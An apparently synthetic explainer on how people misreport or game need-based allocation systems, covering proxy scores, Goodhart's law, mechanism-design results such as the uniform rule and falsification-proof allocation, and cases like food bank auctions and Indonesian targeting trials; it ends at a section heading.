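# Strategic misreporting when AI allocates resources by inferred individual need

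## How systems infer need, and how people can change what they see

Strategic misreporting means giving false or incomplete information about oneself to get a better decision. When governments, hospitals and charities allocate money, care or housing by estimated need, they increasingly use software to produce the estimate. People who learn what information the software uses can change the estimate by lying, hiding things or changing what they do. The resources may then go to someone other than the person the institution meant to help.

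Institutions allocate many scarce resources without estimating anyone's need. In *The Algorithm Game*, a law review article, Bambauer and Zarsky (2018) distinguish pooling, where a lottery or queue treats everyone alike, from discrimination, which they use neutrally to mean telling people apart by merit, risk or need. The American diversity visa lottery is an example of pooling. A fair lottery doesn't take need into account, so people can't improve their odds by looking needier. An institution that wants to reach the neediest first has to estimate need, which it cannot observe. Bambauer and Zarsky argue that this is true whether a caseworker decides by instinct or a computer decides, but that the computer applies the same rules to everyone, which makes systematic gaming easier.

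### From need to allocation

Teresa, an invented applicant, cleans offices and has two children. She lost her flat last month, and the family is staying with her sister. She and about 3,000 other people apply for a rent subsidy from the city, which can fund 1,000 of them.

The city wants to know Teresa's true need, which is how the family will fare if it gets nothing, but nobody can observe that on the day of the decision. The city relies instead on need signals, which are any information a system uses to estimate how much a person needs the resource, such as the income Teresa states, her bank balance, or a caseworker's notes. Software turns these into a single score. It may add up questionnaire points, apply a proxy means test (a formula that estimates a household's poverty from observable items such as assets and housing), or run a model trained on past cases. Das (2022), in *Local Justice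 and the Algorithmic Allocation of Scarce Societal Resources*, gives two examples from practice, the VI-SPDAT, a vulnerability score in homelessness services, and the MELD score, which measures the severity of liver disease in transplant candidates. Both scores rise as a person's welfare falls. Das also suggests training models on administrative records to predict outcomes such as whether a household will stay housed, which may be closer to what the city cares about than a hand-built score is.

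An allocation rule then converts scores into decisions. Das, following the political theorist Jon Elster, describes three common rules. The first serves whoever is worst off beforehand, as homelessness services and organ programmes mostly do. The second serves whoever will be best off afterwards, as some selective schools do. The third serves whoever would gain the most, as in battlefield triage, where medics pass over both the lightly wounded and those who can't be saved. Teresa's city uses the first rule. It ranks everyone, starts at the top and stops when the money runs out. The chain ends with the outcome, meaning who gets a subsidy and how their lives go afterwards.

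Teresa has no influence over the formula or the rule. She can change the signals, and at a price she can change her need.

### Where the signals come from

The simplest signal is a self-report. Teresa writes her income on a form, and writing a lower figure takes no more ink.

Other signals come from records held by third parties, such as banks or tax offices. In Wits University's *Governments shouldn't rely on AI to decide who gets a social grant* (2026), the legal scholar Mark Gaffley describes South Africa's relief grant, which pays R370 a month (about US$23) to people with no income and no other grant. Applicants are checked automatically against bank accounts and government databases. One test of income was whether any deposit had arrived in the account. The deposit could be a loan, or money the applicant was holding for someone else, so an accurate record could mislead about need even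 when nobody had tried to game it. The number of recipients fell from 16 million at the start to 5.6 million by 2022, which Gaffley attributes to the new digital process. In January 2025 the High Court struck down the regulations behind the automated checks, and the government appealed.

A third source is the intermediary, someone who reports on another person's behalf, such as a doctor or a caseworker. In Australia, answers from an aged-care assessment go into the Integrated Assessment Tool, which uses fixed rules to sort older people into funding levels, as the Australian National Audit Office explains in *Aged care single assessment system*. According to Open Forum's *Australia’s aged care algorithm comes under fire*, the tool combines 11 separate instruments, each with its own error rate, and the errors compound. Assessors cannot change the result even when they judge it clinically inappropriate.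 The Commonwealth Ombudsman criticised this in October 2026, as EconoTimes reported in *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions* (2026). The government expects to open a review route for exceptional circumstances in January 2027. Until then, assessors can influence the result only through the answers that go in, which may tempt a sympathetic assessor to slant those answers.

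Passive signals come from ordinary behaviour, recorded without asking. For example, *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (2020) shows that models can predict a person's characteristics from their phone use.

### Four ways to respond

Suppose Teresa learns that the city's formula counts stated income, checks bank balances, and gives points for nights in a shelter but none for nights on a relative's floor. She could do any of the following.

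- Make a false statement: she leaves her cash earnings off the form.
- Alter a signal at some cost: she moves her savings into her sister's account the week before the bank check.
- Change her behaviour but not her need: she takes the children to the shelter for a week, although her sister would have kept them.
- Change her need: she gives up two evening shifts, and her income really does fall.

Bambauer and Zarsky define gaming as a deliberate change that alters the estimate but not the underlying quality. Their example is a programme that judges health from grocery purchases and a Fitbit, a wearable activity tracker. Starting to exercise and eat well changes both the estimate and the person's health, while buying carrots, leaving them uneaten and strapping the Fitbit to a dog changes only the estimate. By this test, the false statement, the moved savings and the week in the shelter are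 gaming, but the dropped shifts are not. Bambauer and Zarsky concede that using the dog could count as either a falsified input or altered conduct, since the dog did take the steps.

Only some of this is dishonest. The omission on the form is a lie, so it is misreporting in the strict sense. Most people would consider moving the savings deceptive, though the resulting balance is accurate. The shelter record is also accurate, because the family did sleep there for a week. It misleads because the city chose shelter nights as a sign of having nowhere else to go, and in Teresa's case they no longer show that. Even the dropped shifts can mislead. The score is correct on the day, but if Teresa takes the shifts back once the subsidy starts, it will have overstated her need for the year ahead. If the city uses average scores to measure hardship, it will also count hardship that its own rule caused.

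Gaming can make a score more accurate. A South African with no income might ask a cousin to lend her money in cash so that no deposit appears in her account. She has altered a signal in order to receive a grant, but she has also kept the system from mistaking a loan for income. Miller, Milli and Hardt (2019), in *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise*, note that calling something "gaming" often carries a moral judgement, usually from the point of view of whoever runs the system. Bambauer and Zarsky expect people to call gaming cheating when the poor do it and shrewd when the well-off do.

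Miller and colleagues also formalise the distinction. A person with signals x chooses the change a that maximises f(x + a) − c(a; x), where f is the decision the altered signals would bring and c is the cost of altering them. For a claimant who is gaming, c is the falsification cost, which includes effort, money, expected penalties and guilt. Teresa moves her savings if she values the better chance of a subsidy more than she minds asking a favour and risking discovery. Some people will not deceive however much they would gain, which the model can represent as a very high c.

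When people change the behavior a system observes, their true quality changes only if that behavior affects it. Miller and colleagues use the example of an employer who screens programmers by their contributions to open-source software. If contributing makes people more skilled, applicants who respond to the screen become better programmers. If skill leads people to contribute but contributing doesn't build skill, the employer learns nothing from the extra contributions. Miller and colleagues call the first case improvement because both the prediction and the applicant's true quality change.

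When a rule rewards need, a claimant who changes their true condition in the direction it rewards becomes worse off, either poorer or sicker. This makes another of the paper's results look worrying. A score based only on a symptom can still lead people to change the underlying cause, if changing both is easier than changing the symptom alone. That is welcome in hiring. In a clinic that ranks patients by a blood marker, it would mean that for some patients the easiest way to raise the marker is to skip their medicine.

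### Looking worse off

Most research on gaming concerns people who want to look good, such as borrowers who pay off credit cards on time because lenders will check their history, or job applicants who polish their résumés. Under a greatest-need rule, a claimant gains by looking badly off. The same data can create both incentives. Digital lenders already turn phone records into credit scores, so a phone owner would try to look prosperous when seeking a loan and poor when applying for aid. Under a greatest-gain rule, a patient does best by appearing ill enough to need a ventilator but well enough to benefit from it. Staying out of the data is little use to someone who has to apply to receive anything, though Bambauer and Zarsky list it as a tactic of smugglers, who avoid roads with checkpoints.

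Economists call a rule incentive-compatible when no one gains by reporting anything but the truth. A lottery qualifies because reports don't affect the outcome. Some auctions also qualify, and Bambauer and Zarsky leave willingness to pay out of their study because game theorists have found ways to make people reveal it. Those methods do not carry over easily to need. The person who most needs a rent subsidy may be least able to bid for it, and Das discusses problems where society has ruled out markets. A greatest-need rule that relies on unchecked self-reports is far from incentive-compatible, because any applicant not already ranked first can move up by claiming to be worse off. Incentive compatibility also covers only reports, so a city could make it pointless to lie about shelter nights and still give Teresa a reason to spend more nights in a shelter.

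### When exaggeration does damage

An allocation system makes an inclusion error when it gives the resource to someone who does not qualify, and an exclusion error when it denies the resource to someone who does. The World Food Programme (WFP), the UN's food aid agency, gives an example in its *Methodological Note on Targeting Errors Measurement* (2025). Of 100 households, 70 are vulnerable and the criteria select 50. Of the 50 selected households, 10 are not vulnerable, so the inclusion error is 20%. The criteria leave out 30 of the 70 vulnerable households, so the exclusion error is 43%. The two percentages have different denominators, which is easy to miss when comparing programmes.

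WFP also separates design errors, where the criteria pick the wrong people, from implementation errors, where somebody misapplies sound criteria. Gaming can appear as either. If a man lies about his income, he gets help without meeting the criteria, which is an implementation error. If he sleeps in the shelter to qualify, he does meet them, and his case will look like a design error.

When the budget is fixed, the two kinds of error are linked. The World Bank book *Revisiting Targeting in Social Assistance* explains that money spent on each person wrongly included could have helped a poor person instead. In Teresa's city, anyone who games their way into the top 1,000 pushes somebody else out.

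The general warning about this is Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart. He wrote about monetary policy in 1975 that a pattern found in past statistics "will tend to collapse" once officials use it to control something. The popular version, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure," is too strong for need scores. In one example, four applicants seek two subsidies, and a higher score means greater need. Each signal's natural value is the value it would have if nothing depended on it.

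| Applicant | Natural value | Everyone adds 10 | Unequal exaggeration |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80 | 90 | 80 (adds 0) |
| B | 70 | 80 | 75 (adds 5) |
| C | 60 | 70 | 85 (adds 25) |
| D | 50 | 60 | 60 (adds 10) |

When everyone adds 10, every number is false but the ranking doesn't change, so A and B still get the subsidies. In the last column, A and C get them, because C exaggerated a lot and B only a little. One of the two recipients is now the wrong person, which is also what a lottery among the four would produce on average.

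*Improving Information from Manipulable Data* (Frankel and Kartik, 2019) models the signal a person shows as x = η + mβγ, where η is the natural value, β is how steeply the allocation rises with the signal, m is how easy the signal is for everyone to manipulate, and γ is the person's own gaming ability, which covers both skill and willingness. If γ is the same for everyone, the second term is a constant that an administrator can subtract, so the damage comes from differences in γ. When gaming ability is unrelated to need, the share of the variation in x that still reflects natural values is Var(η) / (Var(η) + m²β²Var(γ)). This share is one half when gaming creates as much variation as real differences do. Raising the stakes raises β and lowers this share. *Muddled Information* (Frankel and Kartik, 2019) finds that stronger incentives make behaviour reveal more about gaming ability and less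 about natural values.

However, equal exaggeration is harmless only when people are ranked against each other. If the city paid everyone above a fixed score of 75, adding 10 to every score would let B qualify, even though B's natural value is below 75. Ranking also fails when the scale has a maximum, such as pain out of ten, because many people end up tied at ten.

How much people differ in their ability to game a system, and who has the advantage, are empirical questions. Frankel and Kartik note that manipulation need not lose any information when the people who ought to receive more also find it easier to raise their signal. Showing an empty bank account might meet that condition, since poor people have little money to hide, but a claim that requires medical letters, appointments and long forms probably does not. Bambauer and Zarsky expect wealthier and better educated people to be better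 at gaming in general, because they have more resources for learning complicated rules, though poorer people sometimes have more time or stronger motives.

Systems that infer need therefore have to use signals that stay informative once people know they count. Cofone and Strandburg (2019, McGill Law Journal) argue that officials exaggerate the risk of gaming when they use it to justify keeping algorithms secret. They argue that people can game an algorithm only in narrow circumstances, which depend among other things on how closely a proxy tracks what should decide the outcome and how easily people can change that proxy. Stated income bears directly on need, although people can easily misreport it. Phone use may be harder to change but only loosely connected to need, so being harder to fake does not by itself make it the better guide.

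## Truthful reporting when lying costs nothing

Suppose the form in Teresa's city asks how many nights last month the family had no bed of its own, and applicants have all learned to double the true number. The city could issue a new form, promise to double each answer itself, and score the doubled numbers as before. The same families would get the same subsidies, and nobody would have a reason to lie, because the city would already be exaggerating on their behalf.

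In economics, the revelation principle applies to any rule, however complicated. If everyone settles on the reports that serve them best given what the others do, some incentive-compatible rule that simply asks people for the truth gives the same outcome.

The principle is useful to theorists because they can find out whether any questionnaire could steer subsidies to the neediest by looking only at truthful ones. But a truthful questionnaire doesn't necessarily improve the outcome. If everyone had been claiming the maximum of 30 nights, the truthful version of the form would also treat everyone as if they had claimed 30. There may be no rule that produces the outcome the city wants, and even under a truthful rule, people might settle into another pattern of reporting in which they lie. The principle also assumes that the city keeps its promise about how it will use the answers, and that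 lying on the original form cost nothing. If lying did have a cost, a truthful form that removed it would change the options people face.

### Why free claims carry no information

Suppose every applicant wants a better chance of a subsidy, whatever their need, the city neither charges applicants nor checks what they write, and applicants lose nothing by lying.

With everyone else's reports fixed, let p(r) be Teresa's chance of a subsidy when she reports r. If p(r) > p(s) for some other report s, Teresa does better by reporting r even when the truth is s, so the rule is not incentive-compatible. An incentive-compatible rule must therefore give her the same chance whatever she reports.

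The proof still holds if Teresa has to guess what others will write, with p as her expected chance. It also holds if the good is divisible, with p as the amount she gets. A desperate applicant and a comfortable one rank the possible reports in the same order, so the AI cannot tell them apart by which report they choose.

Under this argument, Teresa's chance could still depend on what other people write about themselves, but not if the city always hands out everything and treats applicants symmetrically. For example, when three people divide one unit and all send the same report, each gets a third. If one of them changes her report, her own share doesn't change, so the other two, whose reports still match, split the remaining two thirds equally. If all three reports differ, any one person could copy another's report without changing her own share. Two reports would then match and everyone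 would get a third, so her share must have been a third already. The same reasoning extends to any number of applicants.

That leaves an equal split or, for a good that can't be divided, such as a flat, a lottery. Teresa would have the same one in three chance as an applicant with a spare house. To do better, a city has to find a situation where one of the assumptions fails.

### When more is not always better

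People sometimes want a limited amount of a resource rather than as much as they can get. Someone who needs help washing and dressing may want six hours of home care a week and find ten intrusive. Economists call preferences single-peaked when each person has an ideal amount and likes other amounts less the further they are from it in either direction.

Gibbard and Satterthwaite proved that if there are more than two options and people may hold any preferences, the only voting schemes immune to lying are those in which one voter decides everything. Restricting the preferences people can have offers a way out. Sprumont (1991), in *The Division Problem with Single-Peaked Preferences*, studied the division of a fixed quantity among people who each have a best amount and are less satisfied the further they are from it in either direction. In this setting, the uniform rule is immune to lying.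 When people ask for more than there is, the rule gives everyone what they ask for up to a common cap, which is set so that the shares add up to the quantity available. A person whose best amount is x gets min(x, λ), where λ is the cap.

Say an agency has 30 hours of home care a week for three people.

| Person | Hours wanted | Uniform rule | In proportion to claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amal | 6 | 6 | 4.5 |
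| Boris | 14 | 12 | 10.5 |
| Celia | 20 | 12 | 15 |

The cap is 12 hours, because 6 + 12 + 12 = 30. If Celia claims 40 hours, she still gets 12, and if she claims fewer than 12, she gets fewer. Boris is in the same position. If Amal claims 10, the cap falls to 10 and she gets 10, four more than she wants. The proportional rule is easy to exploit, though it looks just as fair. Celia could claim 40 hours and get exactly the 20 she wants, leaving Amal with 3 and Boris with 7.

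Sprumont also covers the case where people want less than there is to share, as when partners must divide a fixed amount of work. The uniform rule then sets a common floor instead of a cap. He proves that it is the only rule that is efficient, ignores people's names, and ensures that nobody can gain by lying. Efficiency here means that nobody gets more than they want in a shortage, or less than they want in a surplus. In *Maximal domain of preferences in the division problem*, Massó and Neme later worked out how far preferences can depart from single-peaked before no rule has similar properties.

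The uniform rule is of limited use for allocating by need. If everyone's best amount exceeds an equal share, the cap equals that share and the rule becomes an equal split again, which will nearly always happen with cash. The rule also accounts only for how much people want, not how badly they want it. Celia and Boris are both capped at 12 hours, even though Celia may be bedridden and Boris merely tired.

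### Making a claim here cost something there

If the same people come back many times, or several goods are on offer, the city can ration claims. *Overcoming Incentive Constraints by Linking Decisions* (Jackson and Sonnenschein, 2005) starts with two people who must choose jointly between options a and b. Each person's gain from b over a is equally likely to be −2, −1, 1 or 2. With a single decision, they can't do better than vote and toss a coin to break ties, because anyone asked how strongly they feel will claim to feel strongly.

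With two decisions, they can each say which one matters more to them, and neither gains by lying. With a larger number of decisions, K, each person must announce each of the four values on exactly a quarter of them. Someone who claims a 2 where the truth is 1 must then claim a 1 somewhere the truth is 2, so she loses influence where she cares most. The quota will sometimes force a small lie because preferences won't split exactly into quarters, but the share of forced lies shrinks towards zero as K grows.

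Jackson and Sonnenschein prove that this works for any collective decision, without money, if the target outcome is efficient on average and each person's preferences are independent from one decision to the next. The gain to groups that coordinate their lies shrinks to almost nothing as the number of decisions grows. *Comment on Jackson and Sonnenschein (2007)* (Ball, Jackson and Kattwinkel, 2022) corrects one of the original paper's definitions, which set too tight a limit on the number of lies. The theorem holds with the looser limit.

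A city could use the idea for a hardship fund by letting each household mark three months of the year as severe. Teresa would not waste a mark on a mild month. Jackson and Sonnenschein credit Townsend with a similar device in 1982, a limit on how often an insured person may claim to have had a bad season. But the quota has to match how often each household actually has severe months. A family with nine severe months starting in January would run out of marks by spring, and if the city let families choose their own quotas, they would all ask for twelve. The city can learn from linking when a given person's need is greatest, but it needs information other than people's own reports to learn who needs most.

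### An artificial currency for food banks

Feeding America, a charity that passes donated food to more than 200 regional food banks in the United States, faced both halves of this problem. Until 2005 it allocated food through a queue. *How Food Banks Use Markets to Feed the Poor* (Prendergast, 2017) describes this system, which Prendergast helped replace as a member of the redesign committee. A food bank's place in the queue depended on how much food it had received relative to its Goal Factor, roughly the number of poor people in its area. The food bank at the top had four to six hours to accept a truckload, and a refusal counted against it as though it had taken the food.

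The queue worked by its own standard, since a food bank with 1% more need on this measure got 1.01% more food. But Feeding America supplied only about a quarter of the food banks' food and knew little about the rest, so it offered potatoes to Idaho when the warehouse there was already full of them.

The replacement gives each food bank a budget of artificial money, called shares, in proportion to its Goal Factor. Food banks can spend shares only within the system, where they bid in sealed-bid auctions twice a day. At midnight, Feeding America redistributes the spent shares, again by Goal Factor. Smaller food banks can borrow shares or bid jointly. John Arnold, a committee member who ran a food bank in western Michigan, told Prendergast at the start, "I am a socialist. That's why I run a food bank." But he later became one of the system's keenest users. The auctions were still running twice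 a day when Marketplace covered them in *How a market system helps Feeding America distribute food* (2025).

The bids revealed information that forms had not captured. From 2005 to 2011, a pound of cereal cost as much as 49 pounds of fresh produce. Food banks with plenty of food from other sources left part of their budgets unspent, which lowered prices for the others. In effect, they were admitting that they had enough, which no one would do on a form where exaggerating need had no consequences. In *The Allocation of Food to Food Banks*, Prendergast (2022) finds that "food poor" banks, which bought mostly cheaper goods, got 66% more inexpensive food and 10% more of the expensive kind than they would have with an equal mix of food, as under the queue. He estimates that the reallocation raised the value of the food by 21%, or $115 million a year. Small food banks obtained 72% more pounds per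 client than large ones, and donations rose by over 100 million pounds.

In *Choice by Design*, Altmann used records of winning and losing bids from 2014 to 2017 to simulate what the old queue would have done. He estimates that the gain in welfare over the queue was equivalent to 32.7% more food, with 88% of food banks better off on average. Much of that gain has little to do with honesty. Only 36% of it comes from letting food banks show how strongly they want a load, while another 48% comes from offering the day's loads together, so a food bank can see what else is available before committing. Under the queue, food banks accepted loads about three times as readily because they didn't know when the next offer would come.

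The auctions aren't strictly incentive-compatible either. The winner pays its own bid, so bidders have reason to bid somewhat less than a load is worth to them. Prendergast argued for charging the winner the second-highest bid, which weakens that motive, but the committee preferred a rule that everyone could understand immediately.

The system accounts for a food bank's overall need through the Goal Factor, which the local director cannot raise by filling in a form. The system also had a committee to hear appeals from food banks that thought the formula had missed something, but by 2017 none had appealed. Prendergast gives two conditions for the scheme's success. Over a million pounds of food arrive every day, so a bidder who misses out can wait, and the food banks expect to take part indefinitely. Teresa, however, needs only one flat, so she has no reason to save her shares.

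### Making applicants spend time or effort

The older idea for people who apply only once is an ordeal, a burden such as a queue, a journey or a day of manual labour that everyone who claims must bear. Using an ordeal means dropping the assumption that claiming takes no effort. Unlike a falsification cost, an ordeal also falls on honest applicants.

*Targeting Transfers through Restrictions on Recipients* (Nichols and Zeckhauser, 1982) is the classic statement of the argument that burdening claimants can direct transfers to those who need them most. The philosophers Eyal and Herlitz quote its central example, in which one eligible person would gain 100 units of wellbeing from a transfer and another only 10. An ordeal that takes away 11 units deters the second person, while the first still gains 89. MIT's *Section Handout #11* (2002) explains the paper through its "impostors", people capable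 of earning a good living who cut their earnings to qualify for welfare. A burden can discourage them even when the government can't tell them from the people it means to help. However, the 11 units are wasted, since nobody receives them. The argument also works only if claiming is worth more, relative to the burden, to people who need the transfer more.

In *Self-Targeting*, Alatas, Banerjee and colleagues (2016) tested a mild ordeal for applicants to PKH, an Indonesian programme that paid an average of $130 a year for up to six years. PKH was meant for roughly the poorest 5% of households in the study area, which the government selected with a proxy means test based on about 30 items such as roofing material and motorbike ownership. In a randomly chosen half of the study's 400 villages, officials followed the usual procedure of listing likely households, testing them at home and enrolling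 those that passed. In the other half, households had to travel to a registration site and queue for the same test. The site was nearby for half of these villages and farther away for the rest. Applying cost about $1.70 on average in time and travel.

Alatas and colleagues had measured households' consumption before anyone heard of the programme. In villages where people had to apply, beneficiaries consumed 21% less per head than beneficiaries in the other villages, and the very poorest households were twice as likely to receive the grant. This was partly because the usual procedure never reached many poor households. But applicants were also poorer than their possessions suggested, so the researchers estimate that applications would have targeted the poor better than even a test of every household in the village. They calculate that, for the same budget, requiring applications reduces the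 poverty gap, the amount by which poor households fall short of the poverty line, by 29 to 41% more than the usual procedure.

Alatas and colleagues conclude that better-off households stayed away because they expected to fail the test. The longer journey reduced applications without improving the mix of people who came, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that the rich simply won't queue. A household with median consumption had a 3.6% chance of passing. If future money counts in full, that chance is worth about $28 over six years, far more than the average cost of applying, so people must have been discounting the future heavily or underestimating their chances. The paper estimates that if households value money half as much for each year they wait, about 44% of the population should never apply.

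Without the test and the home visits, the $1.70 cost of applying would therefore have kept few people out of a programme worth up to $780. Organisers held meetings beforehand to explain that the grant was for the very poor, and gave examples of the questions, from which people could also learn what to hide. Applicants who passed the test at the registration site were enrolled directly only if a 2008 survey had also found them very poor. Officials visited the rest at home and tested them again, and about 32% of those households failed. Some had perhaps concealed a motorbike, and others may have failed because two measurements of the same house rarely agree exactly.

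An ordeal may also deter the neediest. Only about 60% of the very poor applied in Indonesia. In an earlier draft of *Self-Targeting*, Alatas, Banerjee and colleagues (2013) give several possible reasons, including stigma, poor information and procrastination over small chores. A richer household may also own a motorbike and reach the site in minutes. In a still earlier version, *Ordeal Mechanisms in Targeting*, they point out that an hour of queueing costs a rich person more money but may reduce a poor person's wellbeing more, since the lost wages would have paid for food. In Indonesia, the alternative missed even more of the poorest, but that result doesn't settle the objection for other programmes. When a service is for sick, disabled or exhausted people, the condition that creates the need also makes queueing harder, so a longer queue could easily favour the healthiest applicants.

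### Asking the neighbours

If Teresa's own report can't count, perhaps her neighbours' reports about her can. They may know that she lost her flat and whether her sister has room. Relying on them drops the assumption that need is private, but the neighbours must have nothing to gain from their answers. If they are applying for the same 1,000 subsidies, they improve their own chances by describing Teresa as comfortable.

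The city could remove that motive by dividing applicants into groups with separate budgets and having each group assess another group's applicants. Neighbours would then have no reason to lie, because their answers wouldn't affect their own chances. But they wouldn't have much reason to take care either, and a friendship or a small bribe could be enough to sway them. Evidence that communities choose well is mixed at best. *Targeting the poor*, by Alatas, Banerjee and colleagues, reports on a 600-village trial in Indonesia that included community targeting alongside the asset test and applications. Applications identified poorer beneficiaries than the asset test did, and community targeting did less well.

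Comparing people's reports is a more mechanical way to use other people's information. *Efficiency, Feasibility, and Incentive-Awareness in Constrained Online Resource Allocation* (Dai, Golrezaei and Jaillet, 2025) describes a rule by Yin and colleagues for agents who face the same distribution of needs over many rounds. Anyone who keeps claiming more than the others stands out, so the rule can discourage lying without payments. It relies on everyone being alike over time, because a family with unusually bad luck would look the same as a family that lies.

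### When today's claims move tomorrow's prices

Dai and colleagues study what happens without that similarity. Their examples include governments that repeatedly assign ventilators or mobile health units to regions while staying within limits on staff and transport. Software for such problems usually keeps a shadow price for each limited input, an internal number that rises when the input is running out too fast and falls when there is plenty. In every round, it subtracts the shadow cost of serving each agent from the value that agent reported, and gives the unit to the agent with the highest result.

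A false report can change who wins now and, by changing what gets used up, the prices everyone faces later. A region might understate its need in a quiet week so that prices are low when it wants several units. Dai and colleagues let agents learn by trial and error how to report in simulated games of 1,000 rounds. Under the standard method, the agents learned to exaggerate, and units went to the wrong ones.

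Their remedy begins by charging the winner the shadow cost of what it uses, plus the runner-up's reported value minus the shadow cost of what the runner-up would have used. An agent that cares only about the current round then does best by reporting truthfully, whatever the others do.

Because a lie can affect later prices, the planner freezes prices for a block of rounds, called an epoch, and updates them only at the end. A lie early in the epoch can bring a benefit only much later, and the model assumes that agents value later benefits less. The planner also runs occasional random trials. In an epoch of E rounds, each round has a 1/E chance of becoming a trial, in which the planner picks one of the K agents at random and draws a price between 0 and 1. The agent buys at that price if its report is at least as high. If the agent's true value is 0.5 and it has reported 0.8, it overpays at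 any price between the two, and its average loss per trial is (0.8 − 0.5)²/2 = 0.045. An agent that reports too low a value misses purchases that would have benefited it.

Since trials are rare, the expected penalty for reporting u when the truth is v is only about (u − v)²/(2KE) per round. That penalty can still outweigh the gain from moving prices, which shrinks exponentially with the number of rounds left in the epoch, so agents benefit from large lies only in the last few rounds before an update. Dai and colleagues prove that, in equilibrium, reports are nearly truthful in all but a small fraction of rounds and the planner never exceeds its limits.

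With slower updates, the planner also learns the right prices more slowly. Under a simple updating method, the total value lost over T rounds, compared with perfect hindsight, grows roughly as T^(2/3). In a second method, the planner predicts how much agents will use at a given price before setting it, which is possible because their reports are now mostly honest. This reduces the loss to about √T, close to the best any method can guarantee even when nobody lies. Ignoring constants, the loss over a million rounds is 10,000 units of value with the first method and 1,000 with the second.

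Regional health agencies could make such payments from their budgets, but a city can hardly charge homeless families for a place on a list. Freezing prices without charging anyone would stop applicants from shifting next month's cut-off, but they would still have every reason to exaggerate this month. Dai and colleagues note that methods for repeated allocation without money usually need a substitute, such as advance knowledge of how needs are distributed, a fixed fair share for each participant, or some power to check claims.

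## Allocation rules when faking need is costly

Writing a false number on a form may take no effort, but many other ways of looking needier do, such as moving savings or spending a week in a shelter. An institution that knows roughly how much effort faking takes can look for an allocation rule under which faking isn't worth it.

Suppose a heating fund has 1,000 applicants and money for 400 equal grants. Each applicant has a need score. Without faking, the scores would be spread evenly from 0 to 1, so the fund wants to help the 400 people whose natural scores are above 0.6. Everyone values a grant at 1. Raising a score costs 2.5 per unit, so raising it by 0.4 costs as much as a grant is worth. Teresa applies with a natural score of 0.5.

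### Three rules for one fund

The obvious rule is a cutoff at 0.6. Teresa can reach it at a cost of 0.25, so she fakes, as does everyone else between 0.2 and 0.6. Now 800 people qualify, which doubles the fund's bill, and the 400 who faked have spent the equivalent of 200 grants on faking. If the fund can't pay double, it might draw lots among those who qualify. The smaller chance of a grant deters some people from faking, and faking stabilizes when everyone above about 0.35 qualifies and 62% of them win. Nearly four in ten grants then go to people whose true need is below 0.6.

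The fund could instead move the cutoff to 1.0, the top of the scale. Only people above 0.6 find it worthwhile to reach it, and they all do, so the right 400 people get the grants. But they have to inflate their scores by 0.2 on average, at an average cost of 0.5, half the value of a grant. Someone at 0.61 ends up with almost nothing after costs.

Under a third rule, the chance of a grant rises in a straight line from 0 at a score of 0.4 to 1 at a score of 0.8. Teresa's chance is 25%. Faking her way to 0.6 would raise it to 50%, but would cost her 0.25, exactly what the extra chance is worth. No one else can gain by faking either, and if the slope were slightly gentler, anyone who faked would lose. The fund still pays 400 grants, 200 to people above 0.8 and 200 to the 400 people between 0.4 and 0.8. One grant in eight goes to someone below 0.6.

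| Rule | Grants paid | Grants to people below 0.6 | Cost of faking, in grants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cutoff at 0.6 | 800 | 400 | 200 |
| Cutoff at 1.0 | 400 | 0 | 200 |
| Chance rising from 0.4 to 0.8 | 400 | 50 | 0 |
| Lottery among all applicants | 400 | 240 | 0 |

The 50 misdirected grants go to people close to the cutoff, so the average natural value of recipients is only slightly lower, at 0.78 instead of 0.80 under the strict cutoff. No applicant is worse off than under the strict cutoff. An applicant with a natural value of 0.7 previously had to give up 0.75 to get a guaranteed grant, for a net gain of 0.25. She now has a 75% chance of a grant without giving up anything.

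### How steep a rule can be

The third rule is an example of a falsification-proof rule, one under which no one gains enough from altering a signal to cover the cost of altering it. Perez-Richet and Skreta (2026), in *Falsification-proof non-market allocation mechanisms*, state the condition for any score. If α(s) is the chance of an award at score s, and c(t|s) is the cost of showing t when the natural value is s, then every pair of scores must satisfy

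α(t) − α(s) ≤ c(t|s).

An allocation rule deters faking only if moving from one score to another never raises a person's chance of receiving the resource by more than the cost of the move. A cutoff breaks this condition because the chance jumps from 0 to 1 between two people with almost the same score.

Among all the rules that pass, Perez-Richet and Skreta look for the one that allocates prizes best. When the cost per unit is constant, the best rule is a straight line whose slope equals that cost. A steeper line would make faking worthwhile, while a gentler one would spread mistakes further from the threshold. The line is positioned so that, across its sloping part, the value of helping people above the threshold cancels the loss from helping people below it. This is why the midpoint of the fund's slope is 0.6.

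If faking need becomes easier, the slope has to become gentler. The figures below come from applying the same method to the heating fund, with 400 grants in every case.

| Cost of raising a score by one unit | Chance of a grant | Share of grants going below 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 at 0.5, rising to 1 at 0.7 | 6% |
| 2.5 | 0 at 0.4, rising to 1 at 0.8 | 12.5% |
| 1.25 | 0 at 0.2, rising to 1 at 1.0 | 25% |
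| 0.8 | 0 at 0, rising to 0.8 at 1.0 | 36% |
| 0 | 0.4 for everyone | 60% |

In the last row, lying costs nothing and the fund can only offer a lottery. As the cost of lying falls toward that point, applicants with low scores become more likely to get a grant and those with high scores become less likely. At a cost of 1.25, someone with a score of 0.4 has a 25% chance instead of none, and someone with a score of 0.8 has a 75% chance instead of a guaranteed grant. Below that cost, even the neediest applicant can't be sure of a grant.

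The cost of faking per unit of distance is rarely constant, and small lies matter most when large lies cost disproportionately more. If the cost is the square of the distance, moving from 0.50 to 0.51 costs only 0.0001. To deter that lie, the fund can raise the chance of a grant by at most 0.0001 over that step, and so by at most 0.001 over the ten steps to 0.60. Dividing the same distance into smaller steps pushes this limit toward zero, so the chance can't rise at all. A fund that insists on eliminating every small lie therefore ends up with the lottery, however much a large lie costs.

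Harsher fines may not improve targeting. Perez-Richet and Skreta give an example in which the probability of detection is π times the size of the lie, x, and the fine has a fixed part φ₀ and a part φx that grows with the lie. The expected cost of lying is πx(φx + φ₀), which rises at a rate of πφ₀ for a tiny lie. Under their result, only the fixed part of the fine allows a steeper allocation rule. Increasing φ would punish large lies more heavily without improving the fund's targeting.

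When faking has economies of scale, the best rule is S-shaped. For example, a forged tenancy agreement might cost about the same whether it shows one month of arrears or six. Small exaggerations then cost a lot for their size, so the chance of an award can rise steeply around the threshold, and the risk comes from large exaggerations. The best rule pairs each score below the threshold with one above it (in the heating fund, 0.5 with 0.7 and 0.4 with 0.8) and sets the chances of an award so that the gain from faking the higher score in each pair exactly equals the cost. This comes closer to the ideal cutoff than a straight line does.

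### Why honesty now has a price

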